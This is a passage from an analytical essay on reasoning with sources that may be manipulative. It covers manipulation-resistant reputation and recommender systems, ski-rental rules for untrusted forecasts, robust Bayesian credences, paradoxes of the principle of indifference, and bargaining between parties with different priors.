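All these methods need the target to see the same raters repeatedly. In a large online market, a buyer may deal with a seller only once, after hearing from a few raters for the first and only time. Christiano (2016) proposed a protocol for communities like this in *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems*.

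In each round of his model, two randomly chosen users each decide whether to interact. If both agree, each receives a payoff, which may be negative, and learns only their own. In his main example, Alice loses 1 by doing Bob a favour that is worth slightly more than 1 to him on average, but often turns out to be worth nothing. If Bob reports no benefit, nobody else can tell whether he was unlucky, Alice only claimed to help, or he is lying.

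The protocol keeps a number for every pair of users, the probability that it will let them interact. These all start at 1, so it begins by trusting everyone, whereas the Influence Limiter begins by trusting almost no one. After each round, a learning algorithm uses the reported payoffs to choose how much to cut or restore each pair's probability *P*:

$$P_{\text{new}} = P - C\,P + J\,(1-P)$$

*C* is the strength of the cut, and *J* is the strength of the restoration. Because *J* is never zero, even a pair with a terrible history occasionally gets another chance, so the protocol keeps learning about that pair.

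Christiano compares the result with an ideal in which the honest users knew one another from the start, always interacted with each other and never dealt with anyone else. With *N* users, *T* rounds and payoffs between −*ρ* and *ρ*, the honest users' total payoff falls short of this ideal by at most an amount proportional to

$$\rho\sqrt[3]{N T^2}$$

The guarantee holds even if most users are dishonest and work together. It also holds for every group of honest users at once, so people with incompatible tastes can share the system. Replacing some of the users with films or restaurants turns the protocol into a recommender system.

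Christiano's protocol protects each person less well than the Influence Limiter, which limits the damage an account can do to *c/n*, however many items it rates. Under Christiano's, if there are *k* rounds for every user, each dishonest user can cause the honest ones a total loss proportional to $\rho k^{2/3}$. Leaving out the constant factor, that is 100*ρ* when *k* is 1,000. The loss per round shrinks as the community gains experience, but reducing it to a tenth takes a thousand times as many rounds. Christiano proves that under any protocol, the total loss from each dishonest user must grow at least as fast as $\rho\sqrt{k}$.

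He acknowledges that his method is far from practical. With plausible numbers, its guarantee might require tens of thousands of interactions per user, though better mathematics might reduce that to hundreds. The method doesn't discourage attackers from creating more accounts. It also assumes that honest users report their payoffs truthfully, even though anyone could gain in the short run by understating them.

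### Missing feedback and patient attackers

The Influence Limiter can score a rating only if the target later rates the same item. An account that lowers the prediction for a good film may stop the target from watching it, and then the account loses no reputation. Resnick and Sami list this selection bias as an open problem. A rater also has a separate reputation with each target, or with each group of people who receive the same recommendations. The honest rater who needed 48 ratings therefore has to rate 48 items that the target later rates too.

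The feedback also has to arrive promptly. An account with a reputation of 0.01 could rate 100 films before the target has watched any of them, with an influence of 0.01 on each. If it pushed every prediction from 50% towards 90% and she disliked all the films, the total damage would be about 0.4, or 40 times the proof's limit. The website could prevent this by dividing the account's reputation among its unscored ratings, but honest raters would then have even less influence.

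The proof covers only the account's immediate effect on the item it rates. A false rating may also change how the underlying system interprets later ratings. *Hijacking online reviews* (2026) cites work by Pescetelli, Barkoczi and Cebrian, who showed that even one malicious bot can affect a group's decisions indirectly through a recommender system.

A more patient attacker can behave well until the stakes are high. An account could earn a reputation of 1 by rating cheap phone cases accurately, then use its full influence to recommend a worthless medical device. The limit on net damage allows this because it lets an account do harm after doing at least as much good, which seems fair only if every item matters equally. The website could weight each error by what is at stake, so that a good record on phone cases gave an account little influence over medical devices. But honest people who rate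 only cheap things would then have almost no say about expensive ones, even if they were right.

Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, found a related weakness in Community Notes, the system that X uses to add explanatory notes to misleading posts. A note appears only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. Using past data from X, the researchers found that accounts that had first built up suitable rating histories could push up to 10.7% of lower-quality notes over the threshold with fewer than ten ratings. In this case the histories established what an account's views seemed to be and not how accurate it was, so the result isn't a direct test of the Influence Limiter. The study also left out other protections that X uses, and X has since added new ones. (Several of the researchers work on Community Notes.)

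Attackers can also do harm by making a recommender system more cautious. Some proposed systems use "Not Interested" reports to set a limit on unwanted content, and become more restrictive when reports increase. De Toni, Consonni and colleagues (2026), in *With a Little Help From My Friends*, simulated an attack on such a system with data from the video platform Kuaishou. When 1% of users coordinated their reports, the quality of everyone else's recommendations fell by up to 20% on a standard measure of ranking. The system still kept unwanted videos below its limit, by a wider margin than before, because the attack had pushed it towards its safe default and it was filtering out more of everything. The attackers couldn't suppress a chosen group of videos, and setting a separate threshold for each user reduced the harm.

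People sometimes coordinate their ratings without trying to mislead. In a simulation in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025), readers of popular books added niche books to their shelves, and readers with niche tastes got much better recommendations. These ratings didn't reflect what the popular-book readers liked, but the Influence Limiter would reward them if they helped predict what the niche readers liked. It scores ratings by their effect on accuracy, regardless of the raters' motives.

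Such a system cannot, however, help someone who has good information but no record. An engineer who joins a site to warn that a ladder is unsafe has as little influence as a competitor's false account, and if he never rates anything else, he never gains any. (A later section considers a decision-maker with a single untested forecast, where nobody has a record.) The website could safely trust newcomers more if false accounts cost more to create. Christiano suggests a refundable deposit large enough to cover the harm a new user might do. The engineer would then have more influence on his first day if he paid it.

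## A decision rule given a forecast it cannot trust

A website can score its raters because they keep coming back. Someone who hears a single forecast from a source with no record can't do this, but she can still limit in advance how much worse off a bad forecast could leave her, even if she has no idea how likely it is to be bad.

Computer scientists use a problem called ski rental to study decisions made with an untrusted forecast. A skier can rent skis for $1 a day or buy them for $100, but she doesn't know how many days she will ski. *Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms* (Wei and Zhang, 2020) gives a commercial version, in which a company can pay for cloud servers on demand or reserve them for a year.

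### Without a forecast

If the skier knew how long the season would last, she would buy at once for a season of at least 100 days and rent throughout a shorter one. So the lowest cost in hindsight is the number of days or 100, whichever is smaller.

Without that knowledge, she can rent for 99 days and buy on day 100. If the season ends before then, she has spent the minimum. If it doesn't, she has spent 199 when she could have spent 100. So she never pays more than 1.99 times the minimum.

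Her default is to buy on day 100. No other fixed buying day gives as good a guarantee, because the season might end on the day she buys. If she buys on day 50, she may pay 149, which is 2.98 times the 50 that renting would have cost. If she waits until day 150, she may pay 249 when she could have paid 100.

### With a forecast

Now someone tells her how long the season will last. She could trust the forecast, buying on day 1 if it is 100 days or more and otherwise never buying. She then pays the minimum if the forecast is right. But a false forecast of a long season can lead her to pay 100 for one day's skiing, and a false forecast of a short one can keep her renting for 1,000 days.

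*Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina, 2024; a corrected version of a 2018 conference paper) gives a rule with an adjustable level of trust. The skier picks a number λ between 0 and 1. If the forecast is 100 days or more, she buys on day 100λ, and if it is shorter, she buys on day 100/λ. A smaller λ means more trust in the forecast. At λ = 1 she buys on day 100 whatever the forecast, which is full fallback.

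She provably pays at most 1 + λ times the best cost if the forecast is right, and at most 1 + 1/λ times the best cost however wrong it is. With λ = 0.5, a forecast of a long season makes her buy on day 50. She then pays 149, instead of 100 if the season is long or 50 if it ends that day. A forecast of a short season makes her wait until day 200 to buy, so she pays the minimum if the forecast is right and up to 299 instead of 100 if it is wrong.

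| λ | Buying day, long forecast | Buying day, short forecast | Most she pays if the forecast is right | Most she pays if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (default) | 100 | 100 | 1.99 × best | 1.99 × best |
| 0.5 | 50 | 200 | 1.49 × best | 2.99 × best |
| 0.2 | 20 | 500 | 1.19 × best | 5.99 × best |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1,000 | 1.09 × best | 10.99 × best |

Moving from the default to λ = 0.5 saves her up to half the best cost if the forecast is right, but can add up to the full best cost if it is wrong. As she trusts the forecast more, she risks more for each further saving. Lowering λ from 0.2 to 0.1 saves her up to another 0.1 times the best cost, but can add up to another 5 times the best cost.

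The result for wrong forecasts covers the worst possible error, and small errors usually do much less harm. If the forecast is 110 days and the season lasts 90, the skier with λ = 0.5 pays 1.66 times the best cost.

### Why the exchange can't be improved

Angelopoulos, Dürr and colleagues (2019), in *Online Computation with Untrusted Advice*, consider advice that may come from a malicious source. They prove that no deterministic rule, meaning one that always responds to the same advice in the same way, can offer a better exchange. For any whole number *k* from 1 to 100,

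$$\text{if right: at most } 1+\frac{k-1}{100} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \text{if wrong: at least } 1+\frac{99}{k}$$

For *k* = 50 these are 1.49 and 2.98. If the forecast is 200 days, a skier who wants to pay no more than 149 when it is right has to buy by day 50. But she might hear the same forecast in a season that ends on the day she buys, and then she pays at least 2.98 times the best cost. More detailed advice doesn't help, because a liar can send the same details in a short season. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms for Online Vertex Cover* (2026) extends the limit to a different problem, in which a network appears piece by piece and the algorithm must choose points so that every link touches at least one of them.

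This limit applies to a rule's performance across all forecasts, and for many individual forecasts the skier can do better. Li, Christianson and Li (2025), in *Prediction-Specific Design of Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, point out that if the forecast is under 100 days, she should simply buy on day 100. The default already has her renting for 99 days, which is all that a correct short forecast would recommend, so she loses nothing by ignoring it. Waiting until day 200 only exposes her to a larger loss if the forecast is badly wrong. (It does help if the forecast is slightly wrong. If she expects 95 days and skis for 105, she pays 105 by waiting and 199 under the default.)

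Li and his co-authors also improve the response to forecasts just over 100 days. If the forecast is 110 days, the skier can rent for 110 days and buy on day 111 if the season is still going. She then pays 1.1 times the best cost if the forecast is right and at most 2.1 times if it is wrong, both lower than under the λ = 0.5 rule. A skier who will accept 1.5 times the best cost when the forecast is right faces an unavoidable trade-off between the two cases only for forecasts above 150 days. Whether she should fall back on her default therefore depends partly on the number of days forecast, as well as on who made the forecast.

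### Choosing the day at random

A skier can do better on average by picking her buying day at random. Suppose she will accept a cost of up to three times the best possible when the forecast is wrong. When the forecast is right, a deterministic rule then costs her 1.5 times the best possible, while the randomised rule that Kumar and colleagues propose costs about 1.22 times on average. If the forecast is for a long season, the randomised rule picks one of roughly the first 40 days, with later days slightly more likely. Randomising helps because no single season length is the worst for every day she might pick.

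Wei and Zhang prove that randomised rules have a limit too. If a rule never costs more than *γ* times the best on average, then with a correct forecast it must cost at least

$$\gamma \ln\left(1+\frac{1}{\gamma-1}\right)$$

times the best in the worst case. At *γ* = 2 this is about 1.39. By randomising, the skier can keep the default's guarantee of 2 and still gain from a correct forecast, which no deterministic rule allows her to do when the forecast is long. Without any forecast, randomising lowers the guarantee from 2 to about 1.58.

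All these figures are averages over her random choice, and they assume that nobody can see the choice and time the end of the season to exploit it. In the example with a limit of three, she has about a 2% chance of buying on day 1, and if the season lasts only that day, she pays 100 times the lowest possible cost. A company that makes hundreds of such decisions can rely on the average, but a person who makes only one may prefer the deterministic guarantee.

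### When the forecast is a prior

A forecaster who gives a probability for each possible season length supplies a prior. Kim and Fan (2026), in *Robust and Consistent Ski Rental with Distributional Advice*, allow that this forecaster may be "maliciously misleading". In their first example, skis cost 3 to buy or 1 a day to rent, and the forecast gives an 80% chance of one day's skiing and a 20% chance of five. Renting on the first day and buying on the second has an expected cost of 1.6, because a skier who is still skiing on the second day knows the season is long. Renting throughout, as the average season of 1.8 days would suggest, has an expected cost of 1.8.

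The rule finds the best buying day according to the forecast and then moves it, if necessary, into the range from 100λ to 100/λ. With λ = 0.5, a manipulator can make her buy on any day from 50 to 200, but he can't make her pay more than 2.99 times the lowest possible cost.

Cui and Dinitz (2026), in *Ski Rental with Distributional Predictions of Unknown Quality*, also protect against small errors by waiting a little longer than the forecast suggests, by the square root of the purchase price, or 10 days here. Without the extra wait, a skier whose forecast says that many seasons end on day 30 might plan to buy on day 31. If those seasons really end on day 32, she will often buy skis just before she stops needing them. They contrast their results with earlier work by Besbes and colleagues, who assume that the skier knows roughly how far the forecast is from the truth. With that knowledge, she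 can get a better guarantee and can tell when to ignore the forecast. Buying on day 1 never costs more than 100 above the best policy, so she should do that once the forecast can't guarantee her anything better.

### The worst case for a report of 90%

The same kind of reasoning applies to the source who says 90% when the reasoner's default is 50%. The right credence depends on the share of manipulators, but the reasoner may have no idea what that share is. If manipulation can only remove information from the report, the right credence lies between 50%, when the report is worthless, and 90%, when it deserves full trust.

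Her excess loss is the squared gap between her credence and the right one. If she says 50% or 90%, the gap could be 40 points, for an excess loss of 0.16. If she says 70%, the gap can't exceed 20 points, so the excess loss can't exceed 0.04. Any other answer is more than 20 points from one end of the range, so 70% has the smallest worst-case excess loss.

In *Learning Against Nature*, Che, Li and Luo (2026) reach a similar answer for a signal that might be anything from useless to perfect but is never systematically misleading. Someone who starts at 50% and sees one such signal should move to 75%, halfway to certainty. If a second signal from the same source agrees with the first, their solution implies a credence of only about 79%, because both signals might be useless.

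The halfway point is the best answer under squared error. With a logarithmic score, the best answer to the report of 90% would be about 71.5%. *Robust Forecasting* (Christensen, Moon and Schorfheide, 2020) shows that, for yes-or-no forecasts generally, the best answer under either score depends only on the lowest and highest probabilities she considers possible.

She can reach 50% this way only if she thinks the report could mislead her as much as inform her. A car dealer, for example, might praise most warmly the car he most wants to get rid of, which would make his praise evidence against it. If a report of 90% could mislead to any degree in either direction, the right credence could be anywhere from 0 to 100%, and the middle of that range is 50%. If the right credence could be as low as 30% but no higher than 90%, the middle would be 60%. This argument doesn't justify ignoring a source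 merely because the reasoner suspects he would have said 90% regardless.

She would also choose 50% if she minimised her worst total loss instead of her worst excess loss. If she says 50%, her expected squared error is 0.25 whatever the right credence is, and if she says anything else, it is higher than that when the right credence is 50%. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, prove a general form of this result, in which minimising the worst total loss means choosing the most uncertain probability in the range. Che and colleagues reject this standard because it would make people ignore any data that might be useless. Excess loss seems the better measure here because it leaves out the uncertainty she can't avoid.

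### How likely is the worst case?

These rules ignore how likely the worst case is. Wei and Zhang themselves call worst-case analysis "far too pessimistic" for many practical settings. With λ = 0.5, the skier pays about three times the lowest possible cost only if the season ends around day 50 or lasts at least 200 days. A lying forecaster doesn't usually control when the season ends.

If every season length from 1 to 200 days is equally likely, the default rule costs the skier 1.50 times the lowest possible amount on average. The λ = 0.5 rule costs an average of 1.25 times that amount with honest forecasts, and 1.59 times if the forecaster knows the true length and always gives the forecast that will cost her most. She should use the forecast unless more than about 74% of such forecasters are malicious. If she had instead used the worst-case guarantees, which are 2 for the default rule and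 1.5 (honest forecasts) and 3 (malicious ones) for the λ = 0.5 rule, she would have stopped using the forecast at one third.

But that calculation needs a prior over season lengths, and she may not trust that prior either. In this situation, robust Bayesian statisticians use a set of plausible priors. They work out the expected loss of each possible action under each prior, then choose the action whose highest expected loss is smallest. *Gamma-Minimax Wavelet Shrinkage with Three-Point Priors* (2022) places this method between ordinary Bayesian reasoning and the pure worst-case approach, which guards against bad outcomes "however unlikely". *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) explains that the method is ordinary Bayesian reasoning when the set contains a single prior and pure worst-case reasoning when it contains every possible prior.

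One common way to build such a set is to contaminate a prior. The reasoner supposes that the stated prior holds with probability 1 − *ε* and that anything at all may be true with probability *ε*. A skier who hears a forecast of a long season then pays, on average, at most

$$(1-\varepsilon)(1+\lambda)+\varepsilon\left(1+\frac{1}{\lambda}\right)$$

times the best cost. This is smallest when λ is the square root of *ε*/(1 − *ε*), up to a maximum of 1. If one forecast in ten may be wrong, she should set λ to a third. If one in five may be wrong, λ = 0.5 is best, and she should ignore the forecast only if at least half may be wrong.

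Contamination also gives a sensible answer for the report of 90%. Let *m* be the share of such reports that come from manipulators, and suppose that she knows nothing about what they are trying to do. If all their reports were false, the right credence would be 0.9(1 − *m*), and if all were true, it would be higher by *m*. The middle of that range is

$$0.9(1-m)+0.5m$$

This is the correct discounting formula when manipulators report 90% regardless of the truth. With *m* at 56%, the range is 40% to 96%, and its midpoint is again 68%. She needs to know how many manipulators there are, but not what they want. The midpoint falls to 50% only if every 90% report is manipulative.

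She still has to choose *ε* or *m*, and without a record of the source's past forecasts she has to rely on judgement.

It also matters when she applies the method. *Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (2024) warns that choosing a rule before seeing the data and choosing an action afterwards can give different answers, even with the same set of priors. Suppose her default is 20% and she thinks a report could mean anything. If she waits until she has heard it, the right credence could be anywhere from 0 to 100%, so she says 50%. If she chooses a rule beforehand, her later credences should average 20%, as the judge's had to average 30%, and the rule with the smallest worst-case excess loss is to stay at 20% whatever she hears. Choosing beforehand therefore prevents a source she doesn't trust at all from raising her credence to 50% just by speaking.

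## Whether a neutral default exists: the cube factory

The rules in the last section assume that the reasoner already has a default, such as 50% or 20%, that the source didn't choose. If she has no earlier view, she may try to get a default from her ignorance by using the principle of indifference, which spreads her credence evenly over the possibilities. Shackel, in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference* (2007), stresses that this principle is supposed to work for any set of possibilities and to need only equal ignorance to fix the probabilities.

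Van Fraassen gave a well-known counterexample in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989). Suppose all we know about a factory is that it makes cubes with sides of up to 1 metre. (His cubes were at most 2 cm across.) How likely is the next cube to have a side of half a metre or less? If we spread our credence evenly over the possible side lengths, the answer is 1/2. But a half-metre cube has faces of a quarter of a square metre, so an even spread over face area gives 1/4. Its volume is an eighth of a cubic metre, so an even spread over volume gives 1/8. The cubes are the same in all three cases, and we are just as ignorant about their volume as about their sides.

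Whoever words the question can therefore choose the default. A dealer can lead a buyer to expect small cubes by talking about length, or large cubes by talking about volume. The dealer doesn't need to lie or even mention a probability, so discounting the probabilities that dealers state doesn't help her.

A dealer has even more room to shift the probability through his choice of description if the cubes have a minimum size, say 10 cm. He can then ask how many cubes would fit along a metre of shelf. The answer is between 1 and 10, counting fractions of a cube, and cubes smaller than half a metre cover eight-ninths of that range. The table gives the chance that a side is half a metre or less under each description.

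| Quantity spread evenly | Sides up to 1 m, no minimum | Sides from 10 cm to 1 m |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | 12.5% | 12% |
| Face area | 25% | 24% |
| Side | 50% | 44% |
| Cubes per metre of shelf | no answer | 89% |

The buyer could average the answers for side, face area and volume, which gives 29% when there is no minimum. But if the dealer adds weight and total surface area to the list, the average falls to 25%, even though weight is proportional to volume and surface area is six times face area. Shackel argues that being indifferent between the different ways of applying indifference also fails.

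The problem also arises with short lists. *Against Self-Location* (2024) points out that the finite list of outcomes a question comes with may be the wrong one to spread credence over. If someone asks whether a parcel is late because of the supplier, spreading credence evenly gives the supplier a 50% chance of being at fault. If they ask whether the cause was the supplier, the carrier, the warehouse or customs, the supplier's chance is 25%. *An attempt at reading Keynes' Treatise on Probability* (2010) calls this a standard criticism and finds it in Bertrand's work of 1889.

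The reasoner also can't assign 50% to every yes-or-no question. If she gave each day of next week a 50% chance of being the hottest, someone could sell her a $1 bet on each day for 50 cents. She would pay $3.50 for the seven bets and, barring ties, get back exactly $1.

### Experiments on the wording of questions

People's probabilities move towards an even spread over whatever categories they have in mind. In *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty* (2003), the psychologists Fox and Rottenstreich asked some people how likely it was that Sunday would be hotter than any other day next week, which suggests two possibilities. They asked others how likely it was that the hottest day would be Sunday, which suggests seven. Each person also answered similar questions about a sports league and a share price. Of the answers from the 41 people who saw two-way wordings, 19% were exactly one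 half, and another 19% matched an even spread over all the days, teams or shares. Of the answers from the 53 people who saw the other wordings, 8% were exactly one half and 49% matched the even spread over all the days, teams or shares.

To test whether the seven-way wording simply makes people give lower numbers, Fox and Rottenstreich asked 42 other people whether the hottest day would be a weekday. Counting days now gives five-sevenths, or 71%, which is more than a half. As expected, the seven-way wording produced the higher average, 72% against 61%.

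The effect persisted when people had some relevant information. After reading part of a recommendation letter for a job applicant, people gave her a median chance of 40% under the two-way wording and 23% under a wording that suggested ten possibilities. In the last experiment, people chose between a sure payment and a bet that General Motors shares would rise more than those of any of the other 29 companies in the Dow Jones index. Of those who saw the two-way wording, 23% took the bet, compared with 11% of those who saw the other wording.

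The original samples were small. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated four of the five experiments with 603 Americans online. They found smaller effects on the weather, sport and job questions, and none on the question about shares. The effect on betting didn't replicate either, with 21% taking the bet under the two-way wording and 24% under the other.

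*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* (2008), by Clemen and Ulu, offers a simple model of such answers, in which a person mixes what she really thinks with an even spread. If *s* is her real opinion, *w* is the weight on the even spread and *e* is the probability the even spread gives,

$$\text{answer} = (1-w)\,s + w\,e$$

Ding and Feldman assigned people to the wordings at random, so *s* should be about the same in both groups. We can then estimate *w* by dividing the gap between the two average answers by the gap between the two even spreads.

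| Question | Average, two-way wording | Average, longer list | Even spreads | Implied *w* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day | 32% | 27% | 1/2 and 1/7 | 15% |
| Michigan wins the scoring title | 28% | 25% | 1/2 and 1/7 | 8% |
| IBM shares rise the most | 20% | 18% | 1/2 and 1/30 | 4% |
| The hottest day is a weekday | 57% | 67% | 1/2 and 5/7 | 47% |
| The applicant gets the job | 60% | 48% | 1/2 and 1/10 | 31% |

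These weights are probably too low, because the wording didn't control which list people used. A third of those who saw the two-way question about Sunday still answered within five percentage points of one-seventh.

If the model is right, a listener can partly undo the effect by asking the question one way to some people and the other way to others. For the job question, the two averages imply a real opinion of about 64%, which is higher than either average because both even spreads pulled the answers down.

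*The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* notes that the pull is stronger when people know less, which is also when they most need a default. Letting people give a range instead of a single number doesn't help either, according to *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities*.

### Jeffreys' prior

In 1946, Harold Jeffreys published a rule that gives the same prior whichever quantity we use to describe a problem. The rule makes the prior density proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the data would distinguish one value of the unknown quantity from its neighbours.

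A bent coin lands heads with an unknown probability *p*. We could also describe it by $q = p^2$, its chance of landing heads twice in a row. An even spread over *p* gives a 1/2 chance that *p* is at most 1/2. This is the same event as *q* being at most 1/4, but an even spread over *q* gives it a 1/4 chance.

To find the Fisher information, we take the logarithm of the probability of each outcome, find how fast it changes with *p*, and average the square of that rate. The rate is $1/p$ for heads and $-1/(1-p)$ for tails, so

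$$I(p) = p\cdot\frac{1}{p^2} + (1-p)\cdot\frac{1}{(1-p)^2} = \frac{1}{p(1-p)}$$

If we use *q* instead, the chain rule multiplies each rate by $dp/dq$, and therefore multiplies the average square by $(dp/dq)^2$. So

$$\sqrt{I(q)}\,dq = \sqrt{I(p)}\,\frac{dp}{dq}\,dq = \sqrt{I(p)}\,dp$$

Any range of coins gets the same probability under both descriptions. Here that probability is 1/2, and the same argument works for any smooth relabelling.

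However, the rule depends on how the data will arise, which a source may be able to influence. If the buyer will measure a cube with a ruler whose typical error is a fixed number of millimetres, Jeffreys' prior is uniform over side length, and a small cube has a chance of 1/2. If she will weigh it on scales whose typical error is a fixed number of grams, the prior is uniform over volume and the chance is 1/8. A dealer who can't affect her choice of words could therefore still change the prior by lending her his scales.

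He could also choose when to stop testing. Suppose a product passes nine tests and fails the tenth. If the plan was to run ten tests, Jeffreys' prior gives an estimated failure rate of 13.6%. If the plan was to test until the first failure, the same record gives 9.5%. Many Bayesians object because they think a conclusion should depend on the test results, not on when the tester planned to stop.

### Jaynes and the random chord

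The physicist E. T. Jaynes tried to derive the default from a problem's symmetries. His test case was Bertrand's chord puzzle. If we draw a chord (a straight line joining two points on a circle) at random, how likely is it to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle? The answer is 1/3 if we choose a random direction from a point on the edge, 1/2 if we choose a random distance from the centre, and 1/4 if we choose the chord's midpoint at random from the circle's whole area.

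Jaynes (1973), in *The well-posed problem*, claimed that the puzzle has a single answer. The puzzle doesn't specify the circle's orientation, size or position, so he required the answer to stay the same when any of these changes. Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, sets out the argument. Because orientation doesn't matter, a chord's probability can depend only on how far its midpoint is from the centre. Because size doesn't matter, the chance of a long chord must be $(1/2)^q$ for some positive number *q*. To deal with position, Jaynes imagined throwing long straws at a circle on the floor. If we move the circle, the same straws cut it in different places, and the probabilities stay the same only if *q* is 1. The answer is then 1/2, which agreed with the results Jaynes got when he threw the straws.

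Drory shows that the same three symmetries can produce all three of Bertrand's answers, because what it means to move the circle depends on how we choose the chords. He tested one alternative by picking a random point on the edge of a circle, standing a pointed stick there and letting it fall. In 700 attempts, the stick fell across the circle 363 times and marked a long chord in 123 of those, or 34%. This fits the answer of 1/3, which he had derived from symmetry under orientation, size and position, the same symmetries Jaynes used to derive 1/2.

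So Jaynes's method can turn a known way of choosing chords into probabilities, but it can't determine which way to choose them. Shackel likewise thinks Jaynes answered a narrower question than Bertrand's. *Solving the Hard Problem of Bertrand's Paradox* (2014) defends indifference as long as we apply it at the point where the randomness enters. That would settle the cube factory only if we had information about the factory, for example that the machine picks a random length or pours a random amount of metal.

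Symmetry does better with the cubes themselves if we assume that scale doesn't matter. Credence should then be spread evenly over the logarithm of the side. The logarithm of the volume is three times as large, so credence is spread evenly over that too. With a minimum side of 10 cm, the chance of a small cube is 70% however the dealer describes the cubes. But the chance is 85% with a minimum of 1 cm and 90% with a minimum of 1 mm, so the dealer can still profit from his choice of limits. With no minimum, credence can't be spread evenly, because the range of logarithms is infinite.

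### Maximum entropy

Jaynes's other method was to choose the most uncertain distribution that fits what we know. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

For a die about which we know nothing, entropy is largest when each face has a probability of one-sixth. If we learn that the average roll is 4.5 instead of 3.5, maximizing entropy gives a six a probability of 35% and a one a probability of 5%. The method can therefore use partial information, which plain indifference can't.

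Maximum entropy still needs someone to supply the list of outcomes. With continuous quantities, it has the same problem as the principle of indifference. It gives an even distribution over side length or over volume, depending on which we use to describe the cube, and the two conflict. The standard fix is to measure entropy relative to some base distribution *m*. But if we know nothing else, the method then returns *m* itself, so we need a default before we can calculate one. A source who supplies only true averages can also influence the result by choosing which ones to report.

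In *Prior Probabilities* (1968), Jaynes presented maximum entropy as only one step towards removing arbitrariness from priors. In *Ignorance priors and transformation groups*, a chapter of his posthumous textbook, he called translating information into a unique prior the "as yet unfinished half of probability theory".

### The dispute between objective and subjective Bayesians

The best argument for objective priors is that two people with the same information should have the same probabilities. If they differ, at least one of them is relying on something other than evidence. This also matters for manipulation, because a company that starts out 90% sure of its drug has broken no rule if any coherent starting point is acceptable. With a standard starting point, a regulator can ask what evidence took the company from there to 90%, which is much of the appeal of the uninformative priors regulators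 use.

An objective Bayesian can say that the cube question is incomplete, and that no method should be expected to answer it. Shackel replies to this move in Bertrand's case that the question is clear enough, and that a principle meant to work from ignorance alone ought to answer it. *The Indifference Principle, its Paradoxes and Kolmogorov's Probability Space* argues that the matter is open, because nobody has proved either that a consistent set of rules for the principle exists or that none can. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) offers a precise version of the principle within inductive logic, and takes Bertrand's chord as its last example.

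Subjective Bayesians can point out that every method here needed an input that a truly ignorant person wouldn't have. Jeffreys needed a model of the measurements, Jaynes needed a way of choosing chords, and maximum entropy needed a base distribution. Schwarz, in *Simplicity and indifference*, describes the difficulty as saying which propositions are similar enough to deserve equal probability. Anyone who picks side length over volume is already expressing an opinion about cube factories, and might as well state it openly so that others can challenge it.

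They add that with enough evidence, people with different priors will come to nearly the same probability. Suppose one buyer starts with a probability of 1/2 that the cube is small, and another starts with 1/8. Evidence that is ten times as probable if the cube is small as if it isn't raises their probabilities to 91% and 59%. Evidence that is a thousand times as probable raises them to 99.9% and 99.3%. This helps little when someone must decide before much evidence arrives.

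I think the subjective side has the better of the argument about ignorance, but a default doesn't have to be neutral to resist manipulation.

 It only has to be out of the source's reach.

### Fixing the default in advance

Suppose the buyer decides, before she meets any dealer, to always spread her credence evenly over side length. No dealer can then move her default by talking about volume. A regulator gets the same protection when a company has to fix its prior before the trial.

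A fixed default can still be bad. If the right probability is 1/8, a default of 1/2 adds 0.14 to her expected squared error. In the example of the 90% report, the manipulator added 0.16, only slightly more, to the error of someone who believed him.

She also has to set the default for questions she hasn't thought of yet. A rule about the sides of cubes doesn't tell her what to do with a list of reasons for a late parcel. A dealer who knows her rule can also choose which factories to bring to her. Even if half the cubes across all factories are small, he can bring only factories where one in eight is small, and she will overestimate the chance of a small cube every time. Her best defence is to treat his choice of factory as evidence, much as the buyer in an earlier section treated a seller's silence.

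If several people need a common default, a convention may be enough. Like a rule about which side of the road to drive on, it doesn't have to be true. Everyone can see when somebody departs from it, and nobody can change it halfway through a discussion. But people who know in advance whom a convention favours will argue about which one to adopt.

If the buyer can't settle on one description, she can list the reasonable ones in advance and use the midpoint of the probabilities they give. For side, face area and volume, the probabilities range from 12.5% to 50%, and the midpoint is about 31%. As long as the right probability lies in that range, her excess squared error can't exceed 0.035. This works only if she closes the list before the dealer can add to it, because adding a description such as the number of cubes per metre of shelf would stretch the range far upwards.

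Because neutral defaults fail, she has to rely on some information or opinion about the world, but it doesn't have to be the dealer's. She could look up what other cube factories make and use that as her default. This would be an informed prior, but the dealer would have had no part in choosing it.

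## Bargaining between parties with different priors

The cube buyer could settle on a default without consulting the dealer. Two rivals who want an agreement can't settle on one separately, because both have to accept the same deal, and what each will accept depends on its own prior.

Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 1. They can divide it or fight over it, for example through a war, a strike or a lawsuit. Fighting costs each of them 0.1. A puts its chance of winning at 0.7, so it expects 0.6 from fighting and won't accept a smaller share. B puts its own chance at 0.6 and won't accept less than 0.5. These demands add up to 1.1, so no division satisfies both.

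The two chances add up to 1.3, so at least one party is overconfident. If $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the chances that each party gives itself, and *c* is what a fight costs each of them, a deal exists only if

$$p_A + p_B - 1 \le 2c$$

The left side is their combined overconfidence, here 0.3, and the right side is the total cost of a fight, here 0.2.

If they agree to bargain as though the odds were even, each expects 0.4 from a fight, and A's share of a deal can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6. Even odds don't have to be neutral for this purpose, as long as neither side chose them to suit itself. The table shows what each party gets on average if A's 0.7 was correct, assuming each deal falls in the middle of its range.

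| Outcome | A gets | B gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Deal based on even odds | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Deal based on the true odds | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1 |

The default avoids the losses from a fight but disadvantages A, because even the best deal it allows, a share of 0.6, leaves A no better off than fighting. A, the informed party, therefore bears the loss from using a less accurate prior, and it won't volunteer to accept the default once it knows its odds.

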